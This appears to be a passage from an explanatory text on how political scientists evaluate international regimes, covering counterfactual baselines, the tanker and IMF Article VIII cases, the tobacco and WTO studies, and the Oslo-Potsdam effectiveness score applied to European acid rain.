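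Estimates that depend on long chains of events are also less reliable. If an account of a world without the treaty has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole account is only about 33% likely. Estimating how many battleships Japan would have had in 1925 takes far fewer steps than estimating when the Pacific war would have started.

### Following the decision through the documents

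A researcher can also investigate how each decision was made, a method political scientists call process tracing. For the solvent treaty, the researcher would find out when and why each chipmaker ordered its new equipment. An order placed two years before anyone proposed a treaty would rule the treaty out as the cause. If board minutes recorded that the firm would have kept the old process without the coming limit, that would be strong evidence that the treaty caused the change.

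The method assumes that documents record the real reasons for decisions. Companies and ministries write with readers in mind, and a minister may blame a treaty for a cut that the treasury wanted anyway. Governments keep the files on weapons programmes secret for decades or destroy them. Even with a perfect archive, it is easier to tell whether a regime played a part in a decision than how many tonnes or warheads it accounted for.

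Von Stein advises researchers who work this way to look at a state's conduct from well before it signed as well as after, and to ask why it signed. A new government may have both signed the treaty and changed the policy, and researchers would miss this if their records began with the treaty.

Documents can also show that the alternative to a rule was a different rule. Mitchell (1995) reports in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that most shipping states objected to requiring separate tanks for ballast water on tankers. They accepted the requirement largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Without the tank requirement, the United States would still have been pressing for something stricter, so we cannot assume that tankers would have stayed as they were.

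### Two rules for the same tankers

The tanker rules allow a much better comparison than most regimes do. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares two sets of rules within the same regime, one that tanker operators widely broke and one that owners met.

After delivering its oil, a tanker used to fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, which was about 0.4% of the cargo, or around 400 tons for an average tanker. Captains pumped the oily water overboard before reaching port.

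One set of rules limited how much oil ships could discharge. Near coasts and in specially protected areas, a discharge could not leave any visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole voyage in ballast, it could release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, which for a ship that carries 100,000 tons is less than 7 tons of the 400.

The other set of rules required owners to install certain equipment. Separate ballast tanks keep seawater away from the oil, and crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built between 1980 and 1982 needed the separate tanks, and later ones needed both.

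Ship owners obeyed the equipment rules and dodged the discharge limits, the opposite of what costs alone would have suggested. The separate tanks required by the equipment rules added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, and they earned the owner nothing. Meeting the discharge limits meant handling the oily water carefully, which could save $17,000 worth of oil a voyage.

The $17,000 saving seems to conflict with Mitchell's statement in his 1994 article that owners and operators had strong economic incentives to break both sets of rules. The likely explanation is that they often didn't own the oil they saved. Independent shipping companies carried oil for the big oil companies, which owned the cargo and were especially keen on the limit per voyage.

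Both sets of rules applied to the same countries and industry in the same years. Greener voters, richer governments or greater respect for law might explain why compliance is high or low in general, but they can't easily explain why it was high for one set and low for the other. The remaining explanation is the design of the rules. To enforce the coastal and per-mile limits, an aircraft or patrol ship had to catch a tanker discharging, and only the courts of the country where the ship was registered could prosecute breaches of the per-mile limit. Inspectors in an oil-exporting country could detect a breach of the per-voyage limit if a tanker arrived with suspiciously clean tanks. Missing equipment was easier to detect and punish, since inspectors could notice it in port, or even earlier in the shipyard. Mitchell adds that the equipment rules used inspection systems that governments already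 had and prevented violations instead of merely deterring them.

The no-regime estimate in this comparison is also unusually believable. Hardly any owner would have spent $5 million on tanks that earned nothing, so almost no tankers would have had separate tanks without a rule.

American power may also explain part of the equipment rules' success. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes leadership on these rules passing from Britain to the United States, which was more powerful and cared much more about the problem. Comparing the two sets of rules in the same years makes this explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out if the United States pushed one set harder.

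The comparison also measures only the difference between two sets of rules, which is less than the effect of the whole regime. Having the right tanks is still only an outcome, and doesn't show how much oil a ship discharges. The OECD cites an estimate that illegal discharges from routine operations by ships of all kinds put more than eight times as much oil into the sea every year as the wreck of the *Exxon Valdez* did.

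### Who signs: the dispute over Article VIII

Usually the only comparison available is between a regime's members and non-members. But the two groups already differ before the members sign, which distorts the comparison. Researchers call this a selection effect. Downs and colleagues argued that states write treaties they expect to keep. States also choose which treaties to join, so a treaty can attract states that already behave well without improving any state's behavior.

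The best-known argument about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. A country that accepts the article promises, among other things, not to restrict its current account, which in practice means letting residents obtain foreign currency to pay for imports and other ordinary dealings with foreigners.

The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for countries that had not. Nobody in the debate thinks the treaty caused all of this raw gap of 50 percentage points.

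In a study published in 2000, Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences such as economic growth, currency reserves and the use of IMF credit. She found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were still up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She attributed this to reputation. A government that accepts Article VIII tells investors that it will keep its markets open, and it loses credibility if it later imposes restrictions.

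Von Stein found that, starting about four years before these countries signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In those four years, with the measured differences held constant, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This is less surprising given that IMF staff first urged a government to remove its restrictions and usually suggested signing only once it had.

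A government's political will to open its economy could explain both why it signs and why it avoids imposing restrictions, but no dataset measures political will. Von Stein therefore used a selection model, which tries to correct for unmeasured influences. It has one equation for whether a country signs, another for whether signatories impose restrictions, and a third for whether non-signatories do. If countries that are keener to sign than the model predicts are also less likely to impose restrictions than it predicts, some unmeasured factor is probably driving both.

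For signatories, the correlation between these unexplained parts was −0.53, which is strong evidence of such a factor. For non-signatories it was −0.34, too uncertain to rule out zero. Von Stein then predicted the average non-signatory's chance of imposing restrictions, using first the non-signatories' equation and then the signatories'. The difference between the two predictions, which is the estimated effect of signing, was 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted its restrictions and almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens, meaning that it identifies governments that were going to behave well. This is useful to investors, but the article has little power to hold a government to its promise once conditions change.

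Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. Breaking the promise would hurt a government, so only governments that expect to keep it will sign, which is screening. The prospect of that harm can also deter a signatory from bringing restrictions back during a crisis, which is constraint. Evidence of screening is therefore not evidence for or against constraint. They added that governments may have lifted restrictions early so that they could keep the promise, in which case the improvement before signing is partly an effect of the treaty.

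Von Stein had anticipated that last argument. Countries were more likely to have restrictions in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which would be surprising if governments were worried about their reputation. Countries that eventually signed also had fewer restrictions than countries that never did, even long before they signed.

Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections were stronger. When they removed the correction for selection from von Stein's model, the estimated effect rose by only about 4 percentage points. Most of the fall from 27 to 13 points came from other choices, especially how to account for the time since a country last had restrictions. With von Stein's method of accounting for that time, Simmons's original model gave an estimate of 12 points without any correction for selection. They also objected that one variable in the signing equation predicted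 signature almost perfectly, so the model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999. This kind of model can't produce reliable estimates when one variable predicts signature that closely.

Their alternative was matching, which compares each member with an outsider that looked the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year windows and found 66 in which the country signed in the fifth year and 1,634 in which it did not. For each window they calculated a propensity score, the probability of signing given everything measured. It averaged 0.43 for countries that signed and 0.02 for the rest, so most outsiders were useless for comparison. They then paired countries that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar propensity scores. To capture political will, they included other signs of it, such as openness to foreign capital and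 membership of the GATT. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66.

| Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Signatories against non-signatories, no adjustment | 50 |
| Simmons's model from 2000 | Up to 27 |
| The same model, with a different allowance for time | 12 |
| Selection model of von Stein | 13, then almost nothing |
| Matching by Simmons and Hopkins, year of signing | 18 |
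| Matching by Simmons and Hopkins, year after signing | 24 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points, which includes both Simmons's 27 and von Stein's 13. Matching also works only if the measured variables capture everything important about who signs, and von Stein doubted that they do. The same doubt applies to a matching study of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also paired countries on their record before signing, which excluded any improvement that governments made in order to sign. By their own argument, that improvement may be part of the treaty's effect.

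Article VIII probably constrained governments somewhat in the first year or two after they lifted restrictions. The size of the effect is unclear, but it is far smaller than the raw gap of 50 points.

### Building an outsider to compare with

Sometimes only one country joins a regime, or one member matters far more than the rest, and no single outsider resembles it closely enough to serve as a comparison. Synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of several outsiders. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average matches the member's record before it joined, then treats the average's later record as NR.

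Suppose one country joins a solvent treaty by itself. It released 100, 95 and 90 tonnes in the three years before joining. Over the same years, country A, which did not join, released 120, 113 and 106 tonnes, and country B, which also did not join, released 70, 68 and 66. A blend of 60% A and 40% B gives 100, 95 and 90, matching the member's releases. Five years later, A releases 80 tonnes and B releases 60, so the blend is 72. If the member releases 60, the estimated effect of joining is a cut of 12 tonnes.

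A match over three years could easily be luck, so the method needs a long record. It also assumes that nothing else happened to the member alone, and that the regime did not affect the outsiders. If some of the member's factories moved to A, they would raise A's releases, and the treaty would look more effective even though it had only moved the pollution. A regime that almost every country has joined leaves few outsiders to blend.

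### The tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's convention on tobacco control has that last problem, because it binds 181 countries, all but 13 members of the United Nations. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared cigarette consumption per adult after the treaty with a projection from the years before it. The data ran from 1970 to 2015 and covered 71 countries, which together account for more than 95% of the world's cigarette consumption.

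Their first method, interrupted time series analysis, is a more careful form of before-and-after comparison. The researcher fits a line to the years before the intervention, extends it, and tests whether the later data jump away from the line or follow a different slope. World consumption rose until about 1985 and then fell. A straight line would fit that pattern badly, so Hoffman and colleagues analysed the yearly change in consumption instead.

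They found no statistically significant break in the trend after 2003, when governments adopted the convention. Consumption per adult fell by 24 fewer cigarettes each year than the earlier trend implied, but the confidence interval ran from −1 to 49. The result held when they moved the starting date back to 1999, when negotiations began, or used the year the convention became binding in each country.

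The line is a demanding standard, though, because on it the decline speeds up even without the convention. Consumption on this line was falling by roughly 33 cigarettes per adult a year in 2003, and the annual fall would have reached about 49 by 2013. A convention that kept the decline steady at 33 a year would look useless or even harmful by this test.

The second method forecast consumption in 70 countries from data on their economies, politics, tobacco industries and human development, assuming that the relationship between these factors and smoking would stay the same as before 2003. By 2008, actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult a year above the forecast. But only a gap of at least 364 would have fallen outside the 95% range, so the convention could have prevented a couple of hundred cigarettes per adult a year without a statistically detectable effect.

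The world figure also combines very different results for richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to places with weaker rules. They also mention rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and the strict tobacco rules that new members of the European Union had to adopt. If companies did move their marketing, the convention changed behaviour a good deal, partly for the worse.

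Other studies have found that cigarette taxes and advertising bans work where governments fully implement them, and nothing here casts doubt on that. The question is whether the convention led to more of these measures. Margaret Chan, then head of the World Health Organization, once called it the most powerful tool available for reducing the global burden of disease. The findings are good evidence against a claim that large, but weak evidence that the convention had no effect.

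### The World Trade Organization and torture

Researchers can use a placebo test to check whether a statistical method finds effects where there are none. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) ran one in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* They collected 16 published studies of subjects other than trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. They then reran 94 of the original statistical models with one extra variable, whether the country belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the GATT.

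A result counted as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time, so an irrelevant variable should have been significant in nine or ten of the 94 models. WTO membership was significant in 34% of them. In 25 models, chance alone would produce the result less than 1% of the time. Membership appeared to reduce torture by 4.3%, lengthen lives by about 2% and make a country 6% more likely to have a legislature.

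The problem was fairly widespread. WTO membership had a significant "effect" in at least one model for 16 of the 34 outcomes. But the 94 models come from only 16 studies, so they are not 94 independent tests. Nine of the studies produced no false alarms.

The usual remedies did not help much. Giving each country its own baseline, which removes differences between countries that stay constant over time, reduced the rate of false alarms only to 29%. Matching reduced it to 31%, removing 14 false alarms but creating 12 new ones. Even when matching made members and outsiders very similar on everything measured, false alarms were no less common. Giving each country its own time trend did best, at 17%, but adding separate baselines to the trends raised the rate to 20%. Chaudoin and colleagues explain that unmeasured influences come in several kinds, and that correcting for one kind can worsen the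 bias from another.

Because trade might really lengthen lives, the researchers repeated the exercise with the convention on trade in endangered species, which requires licences for a tiny fraction of world trade. Membership of that treaty was significant in 27% of the models and seemed to reduce infant mortality by 8.1%. A treaty that covers so little trade is unlikely to have had that effect, so the result is probably spurious.

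This means that a significant coefficient from a well-matched sample is weaker evidence than it appears. It doesn't prove that Simmons and Hopkins were wrong about Article VIII. There is good reason to expect a promise about currency restrictions to affect those restrictions, but not to expect the WTO to affect torture.

Chaudoin and colleagues recommend asking how strong the unmeasured influences on joining would have to be, compared with the measured ones, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If they would have to be twice as strong, the result is fairly safe, provided the researcher has measured the most important influences. Measuring only trivial ones makes a reassuring answer too easy to get. A simpler check is to run the same model on an outcome that the regime could not have affected.

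### 224 evaluations together

Three years after the tobacco study, many of the same researchers tried to assess treaties in general. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effects with numbers. They combined the results of 82 of these in a meta-analysis, a statistical average across studies.

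In *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, Steven Hoffman describes his team's study of treaties in six areas: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance. Only treaties on trade and finance were associated with progress towards their goals. The researchers also examined procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement, and only enforcement was associated with better results. They had planned the comparisons by policy area and by enforcement well in advance, in a 2016 protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they are unlikely to have tried many comparisons and picked the ones that showed an effect.

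The 82 studies cover only 53 treaties, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus, and there are more than 250,000 in the world. Researchers don't choose treaties to study at random. The abstract describes the 82 studies as higher-quality, but Poirier says they were the ones that reported enough detail.

A meta-analysis also inherits the selection effects in the studies it combines, and these may bias results in different directions in different areas. Governments that already want open markets join trade and finance agreements, as von Stein argued about Article VIII, and that makes the agreements look effective. Selection may instead make human rights treaties look harmful. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects of all, and this may be partly because repressive governments sign it for the diplomatic reward, as YFile, York University's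 news site, suggests. Differences in who joins could therefore explain at least some of the gap between trade and everything else. Even for trade, economists have argued for two decades over whether WTO membership increases it at all, and their answers change with the method.

Hoffman reports that treaties which had an impact seemed to have it by changing norms and expectations. Ratification had much smaller effects, and entry into force had none. This complicates the comparison of members with outsiders, because new norms can spread to countries that never sign. If they do, a study that uses those countries to estimate what would have happened without the regime (NR) will underestimate the treaty's effect.

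Hoffman concludes that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. This conclusion is too strong, because some treaties may work well even if researchers can't distinguish the average effect from zero. States also choose whether to accept enforcement, and they may accept it mainly where they already intend to comply.

The tanker rules are better evidence that enforcement matters, because the same states and companies were subject to both sets of rules. But the penalty in that case worked only because inspectors could see a breach, whereas transparency was not associated with success in the meta-analysis.

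## Measuring how much of the problem was solved

Suppose again that the ten countries around the sea would have released 1,500 tonnes of solvent a year without their treaty, and released 800 with it. To judge how much of the problem the treaty solved, an evaluator also needs to compare these figures with the result a perfect regime would have achieved. Political scientists call this result the collective optimum, or CO.

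### The Oslo-Potsdam score

If a perfect regime would have cut releases to the 200 tonnes that the fish can tolerate, there was room for an improvement of 1,300 tonnes. The treaty delivered 700 of them, or 54%. Helm and Sprinz turned this calculation into a general formula, in which AP is actual performance and NR is the no-regime counterfactual:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

Researchers call it the Oslo-Potsdam solution, after the cities where its inventors worked. The formula gives the same answer for tonnes released as for percentage cuts, because with tonnes both differences are negative and the signs cancel. A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything a perfect regime would have. A regime that made matters worse scores below 0. One that went past the optimum would score above 1, but Helm and Sprinz record it as 1. If NR and CO are equal, a regime had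 nothing to improve, and the formula gives no score because it divides by zero.

Small errors matter a great deal when NR and CO are close together. If actual performance turns out to be one percentage point better, the top of the fraction grows by one and the bottom stays the same, so the score rises by:

S = 1 / (CO − NR)

Helm and Sprinz call this the sensitivity of the score. Each point of AP changes the score by 0.02 when the gap between NR and CO is 50 points, and by 0.20 when the gap is 5 points.

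Errors in the other two numbers, NR and CO, have different effects. If the true NR is one point higher than the estimate, the score falls by roughly (1 − E) / (CO − NR). If the true CO is one point higher, it falls by roughly E / (CO − NR). A low score is therefore more sensitive to errors in NR than in CO, while the reverse is true of a high score. In a preliminary version of the study, Helm and Sprinz (1999) described S as covering errors in AP or NR, but their formula fits only AP, and they dropped NR from the description in the published article. S therefore covers only the least likely error, since AP is the only one of the three numbers that anyone can observe.

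### Choosing the upper standard

Somebody has to decide what a perfect regime would achieve, and Hovi and colleagues discuss five ways of doing it.

The easiest standard to use is the treaty's own target, but negotiators can set it too low, and countries that never signed have no target, even if they pollute heavily. Hovi and colleagues would accept a regime's ultimate goal as the standard, but not its intermediate targets, because measuring against those confuses compliance with effectiveness.

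A technical optimum is the best result that specialists think possible. In fisheries it is often the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year. This yield doesn't account for the cost of fishing, so economists tend to prefer the most profitable catch.

An environmental threshold works where nature has something like a breaking point. For acid rain, scientists estimate critical loads, the amount of pollution a lake or forest can absorb without known significant harm. Many problems have no such point, and scientists have no agreed method for finding one. They mostly look for it by eye in the data. Staying below the threshold may also cost more than it is worth. Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which most people would like but which seems prohibitively expensive.

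An evaluator can look for the pollution cuts that give the lowest joint cost, which is what all countries spend on the cuts plus the damage from the remaining pollution. This requires damage figures that rarely exist, and the cheapest plan overall may put most of the burden on the countries that can least afford it.

Finally, an evaluator can ask scientists, officials, companies and campaigners to agree on a benchmark, which they may manage even if they disagree about policy. Hovi and colleagues imagine industry representatives who accept that greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 50–70% to avoid dangerous climate change, but who don't think such a cut is worth the cost. However, the benchmark depends on who is asked, and some of those people will have a stake in the result of the evaluation.

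The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose the five methods gave these results for the solvent, with NR at 1,500 tonnes and AP at 800:

| Upper standard | CO (tonnes a year) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty target | 900 | 1.17 |
| Least joint cost | 500 | 0.70 |
| Stakeholder agreement | 400 | 0.64 |
| Environmental threshold | 200 | 0.54 |
| Technical optimum | 100 | 0.50 |

The treaty kept out 700 tonnes in every row. Hovi and colleagues suggest that researchers apply several standards to the same problem and investigate any large disagreement. They do not recommend one standard over the others.

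### What countries would do alone and together

For acid rain, Helm and Sprinz chose the least joint cost and used some simple game theory to connect it to NR. Part of a country's sulphur falls on its own land, and the wind carries the rest to its neighbours. A government acting alone will pay for cuts until removing the next tonne would cost more than the damage that tonne does at home. When every government has done this, given what the others are doing, none can gain by changing its own policy. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium, and Helm and Sprinz use it as NR. Under a perfect regime, governments would also count the damage abroad. The two stopping points are:

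Alone: cost of removing the next tonne = damage that tonne does at home

Together: cost of removing the next tonne = damage that tonne does in all countries

Suppose each tonne a country emits does $100 of damage, $30 of it at home. The first tonne costs almost nothing to remove, and the cost of removing the next one rises by $2 for each percentage point the country cuts its emissions. Acting alone, the country stops at 15%, where the next tonne costs $30. Under the best joint plan, it cuts 50%, where the next tonne costs $100. If it actually cuts 29%, it has covered 14 of the 35 points between 15% and 50%, and scores 0.4.

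Nobody had usable damage figures for the whole of Europe, so Helm and Sprinz inferred them. They asked experts how far each government would have cut emissions on its own, then used an engineering model to estimate the cost of removing one more tonne at that level. If the government was acting in its own interest, it must have valued the damage from that tonne at about the same amount. Helm and Sprinz then used data on how the wind carries pollution to add up the damage across borders and calculate the collective optimum (CO).

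The method is ingenious, but its damage figures reflect what governments were willing to pay after lobbying by industry and environmental groups, not what the pollution did to lakes and forests. If governments cared little about acid rain, CO would be low, and a weak regime could score well. CO also depends on NR, so a mistake in the experts' estimate of NR affects both ends of the scale.

### Acid rain in Europe

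In 1979, European countries agreed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders, and they later added protocols with specific limits. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required that emissions of nitrogen oxides be no higher in 1994 than in 1987. Nearly every country accepted the Sofia Protocol, but several, including the United Kingdom, Spain and Poland, did not join the Helsinki Protocol.

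To estimate NR for sulphur, researchers in ten countries interviewed at least one senior specialist each from government, environmental groups and universities. One veteran expert on the convention also gave estimates for all 25 countries, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the two sources where they differed. For the other 15 countries, and for all the nitrogen oxide figures, they had only that expert's estimates, which hindsight could have biased.

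The first three columns of figures below are percentage cuts, so a negative number is an increase.

| | NR | AP | CO | Published score | Change in score per point of AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur, all countries | 41 | 49 | 62 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Nitrogen oxides, all countries | 11 | 14 | 21 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Sulphur, United Kingdom | 29 | 35 | 71 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sulphur, European Russia | 45 | 52 | 53 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
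| Sulphur, Finland | 60 | 79 | 64 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Sulphur, Portugal | −20 | −13 | −8 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Sulphur, Belarus | 40 | 41 | 81 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

For sulphur as a whole, the regime achieved 8 of a possible 21 points. This gives 0.38 rather than the published 0.39, presumably because of rounding.

The Helsinki Protocol required a cut of only 30%, 11 points less than the estimated cut without any regime. The Sofia Protocol required no cut, although the expert thought emissions would have fallen by 11% anyway. Europe as a whole would therefore have met both targets without the regime. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, note that most of the countries that signed the Helsinki Protocol had already made the 30% cut, or were well on their way, when governments adopted the protocol. They conclude that both protocols mostly put into writing what countries would have done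 in their own interest.

If so, the 8 extra points on sulphur probably came mainly from something other than the 30% rule. Helm and Sprinz asked the experts about the whole regime, which includes joint monitoring and years of negotiation as well as the 30% rule, and scored countries whether or not they had signed the Helsinki Protocol. Thomas Gehring, who studied the same regime, thought one of its main effects was to stir up domestic politics in countries that had refused the protocol. The estimates are consistent with this. Spain never accepted the 30% rule but cut its sulphur emissions by 38%, compared with an estimated 23% without the regime.

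The country scores are harder to interpret. The regime's estimated effect was almost the same in the United Kingdom (6 points) as in Russia (7 points), but the United Kingdom scored 0.14 and Russia 0.86. Russia scored higher because it had so little left to do by this standard. If CO were 7 points higher in both countries, the United Kingdom's score would fall only to 0.12, while Russia's would fall to 0.47. Such an error is quite possible, since another research team found that cutting sulphur in Central and Eastern Europe was much cheaper than the engineering model implied. The model left out options such as switching fuels and saving energy. Helm and Sprinz advise caution about the very high scores in that region.

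Eight countries, including Finland, Sweden and Austria, cut sulphur emissions by more than the cheapest joint plan required. Several of them get much of their pollution from abroad, so they would have had less reason to cut their own emissions if their neighbours had followed the plan. Their governments would also have found it awkward to demand large cuts from others while doing little themselves.

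The figures for Yugoslavia, another of the eight, are hard to believe. Its emissions fell by 54%, and the estimate is that it would have cut nothing without the regime. But by 1993 the country had broken apart in a war, which surely explains much of the fall.

### How much the total can move

Helm and Sprinz assumed that an extra tonne of pollution does more harm in a place that is already badly polluted. Further cuts therefore bring less benefit as the air gets cleaner, so a perfect regime would stop cutting fairly early. If every tonne did the same harm, a perfect regime would cut sulphur by 76% instead of 62%, and nitrogen oxides by 45% instead of 21%. The published scores would then fall from 0.39 to 0.24 for sulphur and from 0.31 to 0.11 for nitrogen oxides. Helm and Sprinz have good reasons for thinking this alternative less realistic, but they had no reliable data on how harm actually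 changes with pollution.

The experts' estimate of 41% for sulphur without the regime could also easily be wrong by 4 points in either direction. Combining the two uncertainties gives:

| Estimated cut without the regime (NR) | Score if CO is 62% | Score if CO is 76% |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 41% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 45% | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The real range is probably wider. A higher NR would imply that governments valued the damage more, so CO would also be higher and the score lower still. The second decimal place means very little, but every score in the table is above zero and below one half, so the regime probably reduced sulphur emissions but left more than half of the possible improvement undone.

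Hovi and colleagues suggest showing this uncertainty better by collecting many expert estimates and calculating scores from the whole spread instead of the average. Researchers can also check the scores against other studies. Marc Levy had used case studies to group countries by how much the regime affected their sulphur emissions. His results agreed with Helm and Sprinz's for Denmark and the former Soviet Union, but not for Spain and Portugal.

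### Oran Young's objections

Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes and the score's best-known critic, objected to both ends of the scale in *Inferences and Indices* (2001). Hovi and colleagues answered his objections two years later.

Young points out that some games have more than one Nash equilibrium. For example, two countries might each be willing to pay for a shared water treatment plant, but only if the other won't. There are then two equilibria, each with a different country paying, and the theory does not predict which will happen. Hovi and colleagues accept this. Game theorists can sometimes rule out equilibria, such as those that rest on empty threats, but several may remain. They reply that researchers can still make empirical estimates, and in the acid rain study NR came from experts rather than from solving a game. This answers only part of the objection, because Helm and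 Sprinz calculated the damage figures by assuming that the experts' estimate was a Nash equilibrium, and CO depends on those figures.

Young also thinks that using a Nash equilibrium as the baseline makes regimes look too good, because it assumes that countries would not cooperate at all without a regime. Laboratory experiments seem to support this. In one type of experiment, each player receives $5 and can keep it or put some of it into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among everyone. A player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, but people typically contribute 40–60% when they play once, and still give 15–20% after five rounds.

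Hovi and colleagues reply that these players may care about more than money, in which case they could be in a Nash equilibrium after all. They add that the acid rain experts knew how much countries had cooperated before the regime and could allow for it. The second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Population, technology and economic growth also affect pollution, and Young doubts that a game between governments can represent them. Hovi and colleagues agree, but reply that every theory in political science leaves things out and that Young has not proposed a better one. They also argue that a biased estimate can still show the direction of change. If an evaluator's NR is 4 points too high both before and after a rule change, they can still tell whether the regime improved. This is a good defence of comparing one regime with itself over time, but it helps much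 less with comparing the sulphur regime to a fisheries regime, because there is no reason to expect the same error in both.

Young calls the collective optimum a contested concept. Hovi and colleagues reply that any evaluation relies on some standard of what is good, and that the formula works with whichever standard the evaluator chooses. But readers then can't interpret a score unless they know which standard the evaluator used.

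Young's remaining objections are about what the score leaves out. An evaluator who counts only emissions will miss what members learned about the problem, which may matter more in the long run. The evaluator will also miss whether the regime was fair and how it affected other problems. Hovi and colleagues agree that researchers should seriously consider adding these later, but want to start simply. Including them now would require a separate optimum for each, or an index that combined them all.

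Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, replied that the approach had much merit as a concept but that the problems with NR and CO remained unsolved. Young was not persuaded that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution*, answered that their measure is imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They added that most alternatives compare AP only with NR, so they cannot show whether a regime solved the problem.

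Young is right that a single number can mislead, but an evaluator still needs some upper standard, as Hovi and colleagues argue. The three estimates behind the score are worth publishing even when the score is unreliable, because a reader who sees 45, 52 and 53 for Russia can tell why 0.86 is fragile.

### A perfect score and a net loss

Young found it disturbing that a regime could score highly even if it did more harm than good. The relevant measure is net benefit, which is everything people gain from a regime minus everything they lose because of it, including the cost of running it and any harm it does elsewhere.

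A regime can have a negative net benefit solely because it requires the wrong members to make the cuts. Suppose each tonne of solvent does $1,000 of damage, spread evenly over the ten countries, so each bears $100. Two of the countries, A and B, release 100 tonnes each. Removing a tonne costs $200 in A and $2,000 in B. Neither would act alone, because even A would pay $200 to save itself $100. The cheapest joint plan is for A to remove all 100 of its tonnes and B to remove none, but the treaty requires both countries to halve their releases.

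| | Tonnes removed | Damage avoided | Cost of removal | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest joint plan | 100 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Both countries cut by half | 100 | $100,000 | $110,000 | −$10,000 |

The total reduction is 100 tonnes either way, so the treaty scores 1, even though its members would have been $10,000 better off without it. Scoring each country separately would show the problem, because A made only half the cut the best plan required and B made a large cut when the plan required none. The Helsinki Protocol's flat 30% cut carried the same risk.

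A regime with a high score can also do more harm than good overall, because the score leaves out side effects, which are consequences outside the problem the regime was made to solve. If chipmakers replaced the solvent with a chemical that made their workers ill, the treaty's score would be just as high. The score leaves out good side effects too, such as the drop in carbon dioxide emissions when a country reduces its sulphur emissions by burning less coal.

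The cheapest joint plan is also not necessarily fair. In the acid rain calculation, it required Belarus to cut sulphur emissions by 81% while Portugal's could rise by 8%. Helm and Sprinz did not include payments between countries in the plan, and without them Belarus had little reason to make such a large cut. It actually cut its emissions by 41%, one percentage point more than it was estimated to have cut without any regime.

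### Keeping the two questions apart

The book *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, by Miles and colleagues (2002), covers 14 regimes, including two non-environmental ones, on satellite communications and nuclear non-proliferation. It uses the same three quantities as the Oslo-Potsdam score but does not combine them. Specialists rated each case on how much the regime had changed behaviour and, on a separate scale, on how close the result came to a technical optimum. When Breitmeier and colleagues converted both scales to run from 0 to 1, the average was 0.66 for behavioural change and 0.46 for problem-solving.

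These figures come from rankings, so 0.66 can't be read as a proportion. But with two scales, a reader can see when a regime has changed behaviour a good deal and left most of the problem in place. A single score of 0.39 could describe either a regime that made a large difference to an enormous problem or one that made a small difference to a modest problem.

The difficulty of the problem strongly affected the results. When a capable regime dealt with a well-understood problem on which its members' interests did not seriously conflict, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1, or 95%. When a weak regime faced a poorly understood problem and conflicting interests, the odds were 1 to 8, or 11%. Mitchell argues in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that researchers must account for these differences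 before comparing regimes. A regime that scores 0.4 on a very hard problem may be better designed than one that scores 0.8 on an easy problem.

Mitchell has also suggested measuring effort instead of results. For each country and year, a researcher would multiply the percentage change in emissions by the cost of making that change, then test whether features of the regime explain the differences. Hovi and colleagues think this approach has merit but point out that it measures what countries are willing to spend rather than how much of the problem they solved.

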